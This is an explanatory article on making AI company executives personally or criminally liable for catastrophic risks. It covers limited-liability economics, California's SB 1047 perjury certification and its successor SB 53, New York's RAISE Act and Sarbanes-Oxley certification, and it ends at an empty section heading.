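# Personal and criminal liability for AI executives as a remedy for risks their companies impose on others

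## How limited liability leaves others with the cost, and what personal liability could add

Under personal liability for AI executives, a named person at an AI company, usually the chief executive or a director, can lose their own money, job or freedom over the company's dangerous conduct. Older versions apply to people who run banks, food businesses and publicly traded companies. Legislators and campaigners have proposed new versions for companies that build the most capable AI models, arguing that such a company could do far more damage than it could pay for.

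Without personal liability for executives, the victims of a corporate disaster mostly sue the company, which pays until its money runs out. Under limited liability, the owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's unpaid debts, so the victims bear the remaining losses. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. In risk externalization, the company gets the gains from a risk while others bear part of the possible loss.

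Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) defended limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, arguing that economics explains both the rule and its exceptions. Courts do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's creditors, but so rarely and erratically that they compared it to lightning. The proposals about AI executives mostly leave passive shareholders alone anyway and target the people who make the decisions.

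### A bargain the company turns down

Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost other people $2 trillion. The expected harm to others is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion. Now suppose a $5 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster. It would cut the expected harm to others by $10 billion, but the company's expected loss by only $1 billion. The precaution is worthwhile for the world as a whole, but a board that counts only the company's money would therefore reject it.

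These numbers are invented, and nobody has a measured value for the 1%. There is some basis for the $2 trillion. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that someone might use an AI system to release a worse virus.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, is the standard treatment of this situation. A judgment-proof party has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm, the socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. An injurer whose assets, y, are less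 than the harm minimizes x + p(x)y. Spending on care should continue until the last dollar averts one dollar of expected harm, but a company with assets worth a tenth of h stops when the last dollar would still avert ten dollars of expected harm.

Besides taking too little care, the company will start projects it should never start. It will go ahead with a launch that promises $3 billion of profit if its own expected loss is $2 billion, even though the expected harm is $20 billion. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

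The size of this problem depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a judgment-proof injurer a stronger incentive to take care, because due care removes its liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. If the precaution cost $1.5 billion and courts treated it as due care, the company would buy it under negligence to escape an expected loss of $2 billion. Under strict liability it would refuse, because the precaution would cut its expected loss by only $1 billion. At the real price of $5 billion, it would refuse under either standard.

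The evidence that firms actually behave this way comes mainly from environmental hazards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the evidence of the judgment-proof effect strong, citing a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins of large-scale, long-term hazards and a 2019 study by Boomhower of drilling. Boomhower's study also supports the claim that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In theory, precautions are cheaper for a firm near its limit, because victims can no longer take the money it spends on them, and the firm could even overspend. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect fades as accidents become less likely. In the example, the discount on a $5 billion precaution is about $25 million, so the effect can be ignored for rare catastrophes. A bigger worry is whether evidence from oil wells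 applies to AI models, because drilling accidents happen often enough to count and AI catastrophes so far do not.

Whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof depends almost entirely on the size of the disaster. Trout asked whether they could absorb a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many of the startups plausibly could not. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude that it was not. The startups' figures date from 2025 and were already changing quickly. Trout put the annualized revenue of Anthropic, one of the larger startups, at about $2 billion and described it as growing aggressively.

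But the harm in the example is $2 trillion, 100 times that $20 billion. With harm that large, the $5 billion precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $1 trillion to lose. The technology giants, which Trout valued in the low trillions in 2025, would meet that threshold. So the gap is widest at a company whose models are as dangerous as the giants' but whose balance sheet is much smaller.

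A company's limited ability to pay is also only part of the explanation. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. On this view, the race for market share matters more, and so does the short horizon of managers who hold a post for a few years and answer for quarterly earnings. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) similarly observes that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. That is a reason to consider personal liability even where the company is rich.

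### What one person has to lose

A court can order an executive to pay damages to victims, a regulator can fine the executive, and either can ban them from running companies or from working in one industry. A criminal court can send them to prison. Lawmakers also have to decide how much fault each penalty requires. Strict liability requires only that the harm or breach occurred. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, recklessness means consciously running an unjustified risk, knowledge means being aware of the forbidden fact, and intent means acting on purpose. In criminal law, the required mental state is called mens rea. Requiring at least recklessness gives executives a reason not to ask for warnings, because one who read a warning and shipped the model anyway is arguably reckless, while one who never asked is at most negligent.

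Making executives personally liable for damages, the most natural remedy, would fill little of the gap that limited liability leaves. If the chief executive has a fortune of $10 billion, adding all of it to the company's $200 billion raises the total expected exposure from $2 billion to $2.1 billion. The precaution is then worth $1.05 billion to the company and the executive together, about a fifth of what it costs. Even this overstates the effect, because a founder's fortune usually consists largely of shares in the company, which the disaster would already have wiped out.

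Trout put the net worth of Elon Musk, the richest person alive, at about $374 billion in 2025 and counted it as a reason to think xAI less judgment-proof. Under limited liability, however, Musk could choose to pay xAI's victims but would not have to. Even if the law took the whole $374 billion and added it to the $200 billion in the example, the precaution would be worth $2.87 billion, which is still not enough to justify taking it.

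The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has proposed at least one such law, a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, which it defines by thresholds such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over building or releasing models, but excludes passive investors and board members without that authority. Read literally, this could make a hands-on chief executive personally liable without any fault. Even so, the $10 billion fortune would cover only 0.5% of the losses from a $2 trillion disaster.

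Fines are also limited by what a person has and will ever have, though the limit is slightly higher than for private claims. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, point out that the state can often collect more from a person than a private creditor can, because people who may be jailed for not paying a criminal fine will empty their accounts and borrow from relatives. The company may also promise to cover its officers' liabilities, or buy them insurance, which removes some of the little deterrence that remains.

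A ban from office threatens an executive's future earnings and standing. Polinsky and Shavell observe that dismissal is often a weak threat because other employers will hire the person. An industry-wide ban is a stronger threat than any discipline the company itself can impose, because it stops the person from taking a similar post at a competitor. Its strength depends on who holds the post. Losing a salary is trivial to a billionaire, but a hired head of safety banned at forty could lose most of a working life's earnings. Someone who has built their identity around running one particular company may dread losing that role more than any fine.

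Unlike damages, prison takes something other than money. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching texts, gives the standard argument: damages can deter a person only up to the limit of their wealth, the threat of prison can deter them further, and a corporation cannot be imprisoned. This is the strongest theoretical reason for making individuals defendants as well as companies.

### Prison after a disaster, and prison without one

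Suppose a chief executive would pay $500 million to stay out of prison, and that a disaster leads to their conviction 20% of the time. If the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it cuts their chance of prison from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth 0.1% of $500 million to them, or $0.5 million. If they would earn $50 million by shipping sooner without the precaution, the threat of prison would not stop them.

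No plausible change fixes this rule. Even if every disaster led to a conviction, the precaution would be worth only $2.5 million to the executive. For it to be worth $50 million at the original conviction rate, the executive would have to value staying out of prison at $50 billion, five times their total wealth. Switching from strict liability to negligence helps a little, because an executive who buys the precaution can't then be convicted. That raises its worth to $1 million at the original conviction rate.

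The rule so far is harm-based: it punishes after damage has occurred. A conduct-based rule punishes a false statement or a missing precaution whether or not damage follows. Suppose the law requires the precaution, and inspectors or whistleblowers catch 20% of executives who skip it. The expected penalty for skipping it is now 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, which exceeds the $50 million gained from speed, so the executive takes the precaution. The penalty and the rate of getting caught are unchanged, but the 1% drops out of the calculation because punishment no longer depends on damage. This raises the threat a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million, whereas the switch from strict liability to negligence only doubled it.

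Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize scholars for using the same terms for injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are not caught. The distinction matters in the example because the company cannot pay, and better detection would not change that. For the executive, the problem with a harm-based rule is mostly that the harm that would trigger punishment almost never happens.

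Psychology probably widens the difference between the rules. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that people respond more to a high chance of a modest penalty than to a low chance of a severe one, even when the expected penalty is the same. Trout cites research on risk perception showing that people tend to either round very small probabilities down to zero or overestimate them. An executive facing a 0.2% chance of prison could do either, but rounding down to zero seems more likely because, according to Trout, overconfidence is common in the AI industry.

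A conduct-based rule has to name the precaution in advance. Shavell said of safety regulation generally that it can only be as good as the regulator's ability to devise it, and the same holds for a criminal offence that refers to a safety requirement. If the law requires a document about the model, a $100 million threat will produce a very good document but not necessarily a safer model. The rule also doesn't stop projects that should not happen. After the precaution, the company spends $5 billion and keeps an expected loss of $1 billion, so it still goes ahead with a launch worth $8 billion to it, even though society bears $15 billion in precaution and remaining expected harm.

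The $500 million figure assumes that a missing precaution carries the same penalty as a catastrophe, which legislatures may not accept. Arlen and Kraakman note that states are reluctant to impose long prison terms for minor offences that are hard to detect, because it seems unjust, and that the harshest sentences must be reserved for the worst crimes. An omission that hurt nobody looks minor. If the executive would pay only $50 million to avoid the sentence that such an offence really carries, a 20% chance of detection makes the expected penalty $10 million, which is too little to outweigh the gain from speed. To break even at that detection rate, the sentence would have to be one the executive would pay $250 million to avoid.

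### The case for punishing the person as well as the firm

If a company paid for all the harm it caused, its shareholders would have every reason to want careful employees. Polinsky and Shavell argue that punishing employees can still be worthwhile because the company's own power to discipline them is too weak. Employees it fires can find other jobs, and those it sues have little to take.

They show this with a worked example. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its chance is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee is careful, and being careful costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it cuts expected harm by $15,000. The employee will take the job only if it is worth at least $30,000 to them on average, after subtracting the cost of any effort. The harshest penalty the firm can impose after an accident is to withhold the wage. A careful employee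 would therefore need a wage of $32,323, paid only if there is no accident. But a careless employee on the same wage can expect $31,030, about $1,000 more than a careful one gets after subtracting the cost of effort. The employee is therefore careless, and the firm pays for any accident.

Now suppose the state also fines the employee $100,000, which the firm could never have collected. The wage has to rise to $33,333 to cover the risk of the fine. A careless employee on that wage can expect only $28,000, so the employee does better by taking care. The firm's cost per unit of output drops from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000, the true social cost, if the state also takes the $100,000 off what the firm owes after an accident. On this account, shareholders should welcome laws that punish their employees, which is a surprising and politically useful result.

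Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, reasons that society should use fines as far as they go, because prison is expensive, and turn to prison when the fine needed to deter someone would exceed what they own. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) call incarceration a possible second-best alternative when a person's assets or a statutory cap keeps fines too low. The expense of prison matters less if the threat of it deters people, since those people don't have to be imprisoned. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that courts with perfect information would never imprison anyone, because everyone whom the threat could deter would already have obeyed.

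Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend a negligence rule for employees, so that those who take care avoid liability and prison remains a threat. They recommend that firms be strictly liable for the full harm, so that the price of the product includes the cost of accidents that happen even when everyone is careful.

In a 1997 article, Arlen and Kraakman argue that if everyone were solvent and rational, the law could ignore corporations and simply make each wrongdoer pay. Real wrongdoers lack the money, catching them is expensive for the state, and they do not always respond sensibly to threats. The law therefore needs companies, which can monitor their own people at lower cost, report them and make wrongdoing harder to commit. Kraakman had already worked on this division of responsibility in a 1984 article on corporate liability strategies. The 1997 article favours heavy penalties for companies,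 with a discount for those that monitor and report. Even a company that did everything right would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. A disaster that caused $2 trillion of harm would almost certainly be detected, so the company would owe about $2 trillion. Arlen and Kraakman rely most on company penalties, but an AI company could not pay one that large.

### Where the premises give way

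Polinsky and Shavell's model sets no limit on what the firm can pay, and much of the argument depends on that assumption. The firm in the model wants its employee to take care but cannot ensure it. The $200 billion company does not want the precaution, because refusing it saves $5 billion and adds $1 billion to the owners' expected loss, leaving them $4 billion better off. A perfectly loyal manager would therefore refuse the precaution, whereas the problem in the model is a manager who disobeys.

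The company can therefore afford to pay the executive to run the risk. Under the conduct-based rule, the executive expects to lose $100 million by skipping the precaution and to gain $50 million from speed. If the company raises the reward for speed to $150 million, the executive is tempted again, and the extra $100 million is tiny next to $4 billion. Segerson and Tietenberg's paper is one source of the equivalence principle, which holds that only the total penalty matters, because a firm and its employees can rearrange any split of it by contract. Taken at face value, the principle means the rule fails, because the company's $1 billion and the executive's $100 million total only $1.1 billion, far below $5 billion.

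The principle assumes that everybody can pay the penalties they face and that any bargain is possible, but bargains over prison are difficult. A board can hardly sign a contract that pays an officer to commit a crime, and a bonus that resembled one would give prosecutors evidence. Many people would not accept several years in prison for any sum a board would approve, whatever they might pay to avoid a 20% risk of it. If the law requires several officers to sign, the company has to persuade each of them. However, ordinary share options reward speed without any agreement about crime. The conduct-based rule therefore works to the extent that companies cannot compensate officers for breaking it, and theory alone cannot establish how far that is.

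Arlen and Kraakman answer part of this by arguing that firms compensate employees for the risk of liability for accidents but not for intentional wrongs, because a firm that pays the full cost of a wrong does not want anyone to commit it. Their argument depends on the firm paying the full cost, and a company that would pay only a tenth of it may still want the wrong committed.

The $50 million reward fits a hired manager with a bonus, but a founder with a large stake can lose more by taking the precaution. For a founder whose $10 billion is all in company stock, a 5% stake, the precaution costs $250 million through the share price. It also saves the founder an expected $50 million by halving the chance that the stake goes to zero. The net cost of $200 million exceeds the $100 million threat, so inspectors would have to catch 40% of breaches before the founder complied. The same law can therefore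 be enough to deter a salaried chief executive but not a founder.

People who dislike risk take more care than an expected-value calculation predicts, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that smaller penalties are enough to deter them. They also suffer more from the threat of undeserved punishment, which is another argument for negligence over strict liability. But these claims are about employees in general, and AI companies do not pick their leaders at random. A harsh rule may lead cautious people to turn down the top job, which would leave people who do not worry about prison in charge of dangerous models, though this is conjecture.

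Courts also make mistakes. Suppose that a rule convicts 20% of executives who skip the precaution and, wrongly, 5% of those who take it. The incentive to comply depends on the difference between these rates, so it falls from $100 million to $75 million. At a 10% error rate it falls to $50 million, and skipping the precaution becomes as attractive as taking it. An executive who takes the precaution then still faces an expected loss of $50 million. Polinsky and Shavell expect such people to take excessive care or avoid useful activities. Arlen and Kraakman add that heavy penalties push some innocent defendants to plead guilty.

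The company also pays for measures that protect the executive. A salaried chief executive with $100 million at stake would willingly spend $5 billion of shareholders' money to cut expected harm by $50 million if that was what it took to avoid prosecution. This over-deterrence can occur alongside under-deterrence, with too much spent on whatever the statute covers and too little on everything else. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the size of the employee's fine, so that the combined bill never exceeds the harm and products do not become too expensive. That reduction is unnecessary when only $210 billion is available to cover $2 trillion of harm, because the total paid would fall far short of the harm anyway.

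### Other ways to fill the gap

Strict liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, spares victims from having to prove fault, but it cannot make a company pay more than it has. Several other remedies address that shortfall directly. Compulsory insurance would turn the distant loss into a yearly bill. A fair premium for full cover would be $20 billion, or $10 billion with the precaution, so the precaution would pay for itself. Trout's ceiling of roughly $20 billion of cover, however, would leave 99% of the harm uninsured. Shavell also shows that compulsory insurance works only if insurers can see how much care a company takes. If they cannot, it can make matters worse, and he finds that a minimum-asset rule may do better, though it would shut out some firms that ought to operate. Friedman would have the other leading AI developers jointly cover whatever a failed one could not pay,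 each in proportion to its riskiness. This would bring in far more money and give rivals a reason to watch one another.

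## California's SB 1047: safety certificates signed under penalty of perjury

The best-known attempt to make AI executives personally answerable for safety was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. For several months, it would have required a senior officer of each leading AI company to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had met the bill's safety requirements. This certification duty was conduct-based because the crime was the false certification itself. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts in a similar way. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the amended bill a month later.

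The bill covered only very large models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to others of similar ability. Later versions covered only models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. The bill aimed to prevent extreme harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

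### How the officer came to be under oath

LegiScan (2024), which tracks legislation, lists twelve printed versions of the bill. The first required an oath on one document and an officer's signature on another. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If so, the developer filed a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury, with a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Someone would have had to sign this certificate for the company, but the bill did not specify who.

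A developer that could not rule out the danger had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual certificate of compliance, though not under penalty of perjury.

Wiener's first amendments, in March, protected developers that wrongly declared a model safe in good faith. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), such a developer would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

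The bill's April 8 text still did not require the officer to sign the annual certificate under oath. The April 16 amendments added the words "under penalty of perjury," so a senior officer who signed a false certificate would risk prison. They also renamed the pre-training claim a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer that did not want to swear to anything before training could adopt the safeguards instead.

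The legislature's June 5 text had relaxed the standard for claiming the exemption, from reasonably excluding the possibility of danger to giving "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as something short of certainty. But the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to claim the exemption before training a model, yet had to train and test the model to know whether it qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted this objection in its analysis for a June 18 hearing, and removed the exemption. The Chamber had also claimed that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether. That was wrong, because a developer could train without the exemption once it had the safeguards in place. But the Chamber had a good point about asking anyone to swear to the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

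The legislature's July 3 text, the last version before the August changes, required two certificates under penalty of perjury from every developer of a covered model. The first was due within 30 days of a model's initial release, and again the bill did not specify who should sign it. The second was due every year while the model stayed in use, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. This annual certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. From 2028 the company would also have had to attach an outside auditor's latest report.

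The signing officer also had to describe how they had checked that the company was complying, including the materials they had reviewed, the tests that supported the certificate and the contact details of any third party they had relied on. The Assembly committee had added this clause in June.

### What perjury reaches

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating, under penalty of perjury, that a material matter is true while knowing it is false. A matter is material if it would probably influence the outcome of the proceeding. For a safety certificate, the outcome might be the state's decision on whether to investigate. The sentence is two, three or four years. Prosecutors cannot prove that the statement was false by one witness's testimony alone and need some other evidence, such as a document.

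Suppose a company's protocol forbids it to release any model that gives a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus. In May the company's testers send the chief technology officer a report showing that the new model does this. The officer reads it, replies "noted", and in June, with the model on sale, certifies that the company has followed its protocol. This is perjury, even if nobody misuses the model, because the certificate is false, the reply shows that the officer knew, and a truthful certificate would probably have led the state to act.

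The clause about the officer's own checks would have made this lie harder to get away with. If the officer listed the testers' report among the materials they had reviewed, the state would learn of it. Leaving it out would arguably have been a second false statement, and one easier to prove, since a jury can more easily decide whether someone read a document than whether a safeguard was adequate. The July text also required companies to let employees report violations internally and anonymously, to keep those reports for seven years, and to share them at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in them. An officer who had received such a report would have struggled to claim later that they didn't know.

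Now suppose the testers had run every test in the protocol and found nothing, and the officer had read the results and signed the certificate. A terrorist later gets around the safeguards by a method the testers had not thought of and uses the model to make a virus. The safeguards were inadequate, but the officer believed the certificate, so signing it was not perjury, regardless of how many people die. Nor would it have been perjury if the testing had been careless, as long as the officer thought it was good enough, or if a subordinate had hidden a bad result.

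An officer who signs without looking at anything falls between these two cases. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowingly false statement. An officer who certified compliance without qualification, while having no idea whether the company was complying, might therefore be guilty. California's standard jury instruction protects anyone who actually believed the statement, even mistakenly, so an officer who trusted a plausible summary from the safety team would probably be protected. Still, section 125 gives officers less reason to avoid asking questions.

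Because the oath only required honesty, a company could do poor safety work without anyone committing a crime. Each developer wrote its own protocol. The bill set minimum requirements, but many depended on what was "reasonable", and it is hard to prove that an officer knew a safeguard was unreasonable. Unlike some other proposals, SB 1047 did not make it a crime to build a dangerous model. For poor safety work, the state could seek civil penalties from the company of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum for a first violation was $100 million.

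In the earlier example, a company comes out $4 billion ahead by refusing a $5 billion precaution that the public needs. If the bill had required that precaution, the company could have skipped it and its chief technology officer could have truthfully admitted in writing that it had not complied. A $100 million penalty would not have changed the company's decision. The July text allowed a court to order a shutdown only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An admission would have brought bad publicity, an investigation and perhaps a worried board. But the perjury clause by itself would mainly have given the state better information, and how much safer that made anyone would have depended on what the state could then do to the company.

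Under the July text, if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, a court had to ignore the structure and hold all of them liable. This would have helped where a rich parent company had put its AI work in a poor subsidiary, but it did not extend to executives' personal wealth.

### Could developers go to jail?

By the summer the bill had split Silicon Valley. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed the bill.

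The perjury clause gave opponents their most alarming argument. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collected several versions of it. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Another critic described the Frontier Model Division as having police powers to jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". In the more sober *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), sent in June, opponents argued that the exemption would make developers "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models for various harmful purposes. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the startup founder Chris Lengerich objected that nobody could know a model's hazardous capabilities before training it.

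Wiener replied in an open letter on July 1. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are harms that a model causes or wrong predictions about its performance. He said perjury meant lying deliberately, as on a tax return or a driver's license application. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) answered a month later in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that Wiener's intentions were laudable but the bill would hinder innovation and put arbitrary obstacles in the industry's way.

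Wiener was right about the law. Someone who fails to anticipate misuse has not knowingly made a false statement, so the bill did not contain the offence Y Combinator described. Brookings reached the same conclusion and added that critics who wrote of having to prove a model safe were ignoring the bill's definition of reasonable assurance. The objection about swearing before training had been fairer, but the exemption it concerned was gone by the time Wiener wrote his letter.

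The Brookings commentary briefly mentions a better argument for the critics, which is that some people warned an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. Most real cases would be less clear than the two examples above, where the officer obviously knew or obviously did not. A large safety team will usually include someone who thinks a model is not ready, and an officer who reads that person's memo, disagrees with it and signs is innocent. After a disaster, though, the memo would look like proof that the officer knew. A prosecutor might charge the officer, and a jury might not believe that the disagreement was sincere. No one can estimate the chance of this, but it isn't zero, and an officer would worry about it.

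Brookings was more concerned that the clause would do very little. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is so hard to prove. On this view, perjury law serves mainly to impress on people that they must tell the truth. By the rough figures used earlier, an executive who would pay $500 million to stay out of prison, and who gains $50 million from skipping a precaution and lying about it, still gains on balance unless the chance of conviction is above 10%. Certificates that name the documents an officer has read, together with protection for whistleblowers, might raise the chance that high, but perjury law as prosecutors ordinarily use it probably would not. Both sides may therefore have exaggerated the clause's importance, although some officers would no doubt have been more careful because they had to sign under oath.

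### What was left after August

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes Wiener's changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving reasonable assurance. They also removed the penalty of perjury, and Calvin stressed that the bill imposed "no new criminal liability". Certificates of compliance became statements of compliance, which companies would send to the attorney general.

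The legislature's final text, which passed the Assembly on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the annual statement and describe how they had checked it. The amendments also required an officer at that level to sign the statement due within 30 days of a model's first use outside training and testing, for which the July text had named no officer.

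It is less clear what penalty an officer would have faced for lying in one of these statements. Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply, while Brookings described the replacement as California's standard civil liability for such lies. Section 115 of the Penal Code also makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, but whether a statement about AI safety counts as an instrument is arguable, and no court ever had to decide. Oddly, the final bill penalized auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in their reports, but it had no matching penalty for the officer whose statement the auditor was checking.

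Companies gained more from the August changes than their officers did. Under the July text, the state could fine a developer for breaking the rules even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final text, it could do so only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and noted that Anthropic had requested it. It said the attorney general could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent or had happened. That somewhat overstates the change, because the final text listed court orders among the remedies without that condition. For fines, however, the rule changed from conduct-based to harm-based, the same change that weakened the threat a hundredfold in the earlier example. The imminent-risk clause restores some of that threat, but only if the state can recognize an imminent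 risk.

The amendments still required an officer's signature but left little to enforce it. An officer who reported a company's shortcomings truthfully would still have alerted the attorney general, who could then have sought a court order. But an officer who lied would have faced an uncertain prosecution under a general law, and the company would have paid no fine unless its breach caused harm or was about to.

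### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

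Newsom did not object to making officers sign safety certificates. The perjury clause had been removed before his veto, so the veto is poor evidence of whether he would have accepted personal certification. What he and other politicians were willing to enact afterwards is better evidence.

### The laws that came next

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require an officer to certify that the company has complied.

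SB 53 does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage them. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two changes that weakened the bill on its way through the legislature. One exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The other cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

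Because the exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness, SB 53 applies to some statements that perjury law would not. Suppose the officer in the second example had relied on testing so careless that no sensible person would have trusted it. The officer would not have committed perjury, but the company could be in breach of SB 53 if it published the same claim. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that a belief was unreasonable than that a statement was a deliberate lie, and SB 53 covers statements to the public as well as to the state.

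The penalty, however, falls on the company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category. It is negligible next to the $5 billion precaution in the earlier example, even if the attorney general catches every false statement and treats several as separate violations. The executive who approved the statement pays nothing under the act. They may suffer if the board or the press blames them, but that was true before SB 53.

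New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, like SB 53, fines the company and doesn't require any officer to swear that it has complied. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements about their safety documents, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so for now only California's law is in force.

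## Sarbanes-Oxley: two decades of executives certifying company accounts

Chief executives of American public companies already sign a certificate similar to the one in SB 1047, from which Wiener removed the oath. Congress introduced this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Executives have been signing for more than twenty years, long enough for prosecutors to build a record and for researchers to study the results.

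In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies to certify their reports under oath. The order covered companies with at least $1.2 billion in annual revenue, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2002). A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification permanent and extended it to every company that files regular accounts with the SEC.

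### What the two officers sign

Under Section 302, the Act's civil rule, the chief executive and the finance chief certify with each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or omission. They also certify that the company has working internal controls, the routines that prevent error and theft, such as not letting one person both approve a payment and send it. According to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, the controls must bring important information to the officers, and the officers must have evaluated the controls and told the board's audit committee about any serious weakness.

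The words "to their knowledge" again favour an officer who doesn't ask questions. However, the promises about controls remove much of that advantage, because an officer who set up no way of hearing bad news has signed a false statement about the controls.

Section 906 makes false certification a crime. Both officers must certify that the report complies with securities law and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. One who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The section does not define the difference, but courts usually take wilfulness to mean that the defendant also knew the conduct was illegal. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate required by a criminal statute would almost certainly know that.

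Section 404 is often confused with the executive certifications, and it costs companies far more. It requires management to report every year on whether the company's internal controls work. Part (b) requires companies above a size threshold to pay an outside auditor to attest to those controls.

### How often anyone has paid for a false signature

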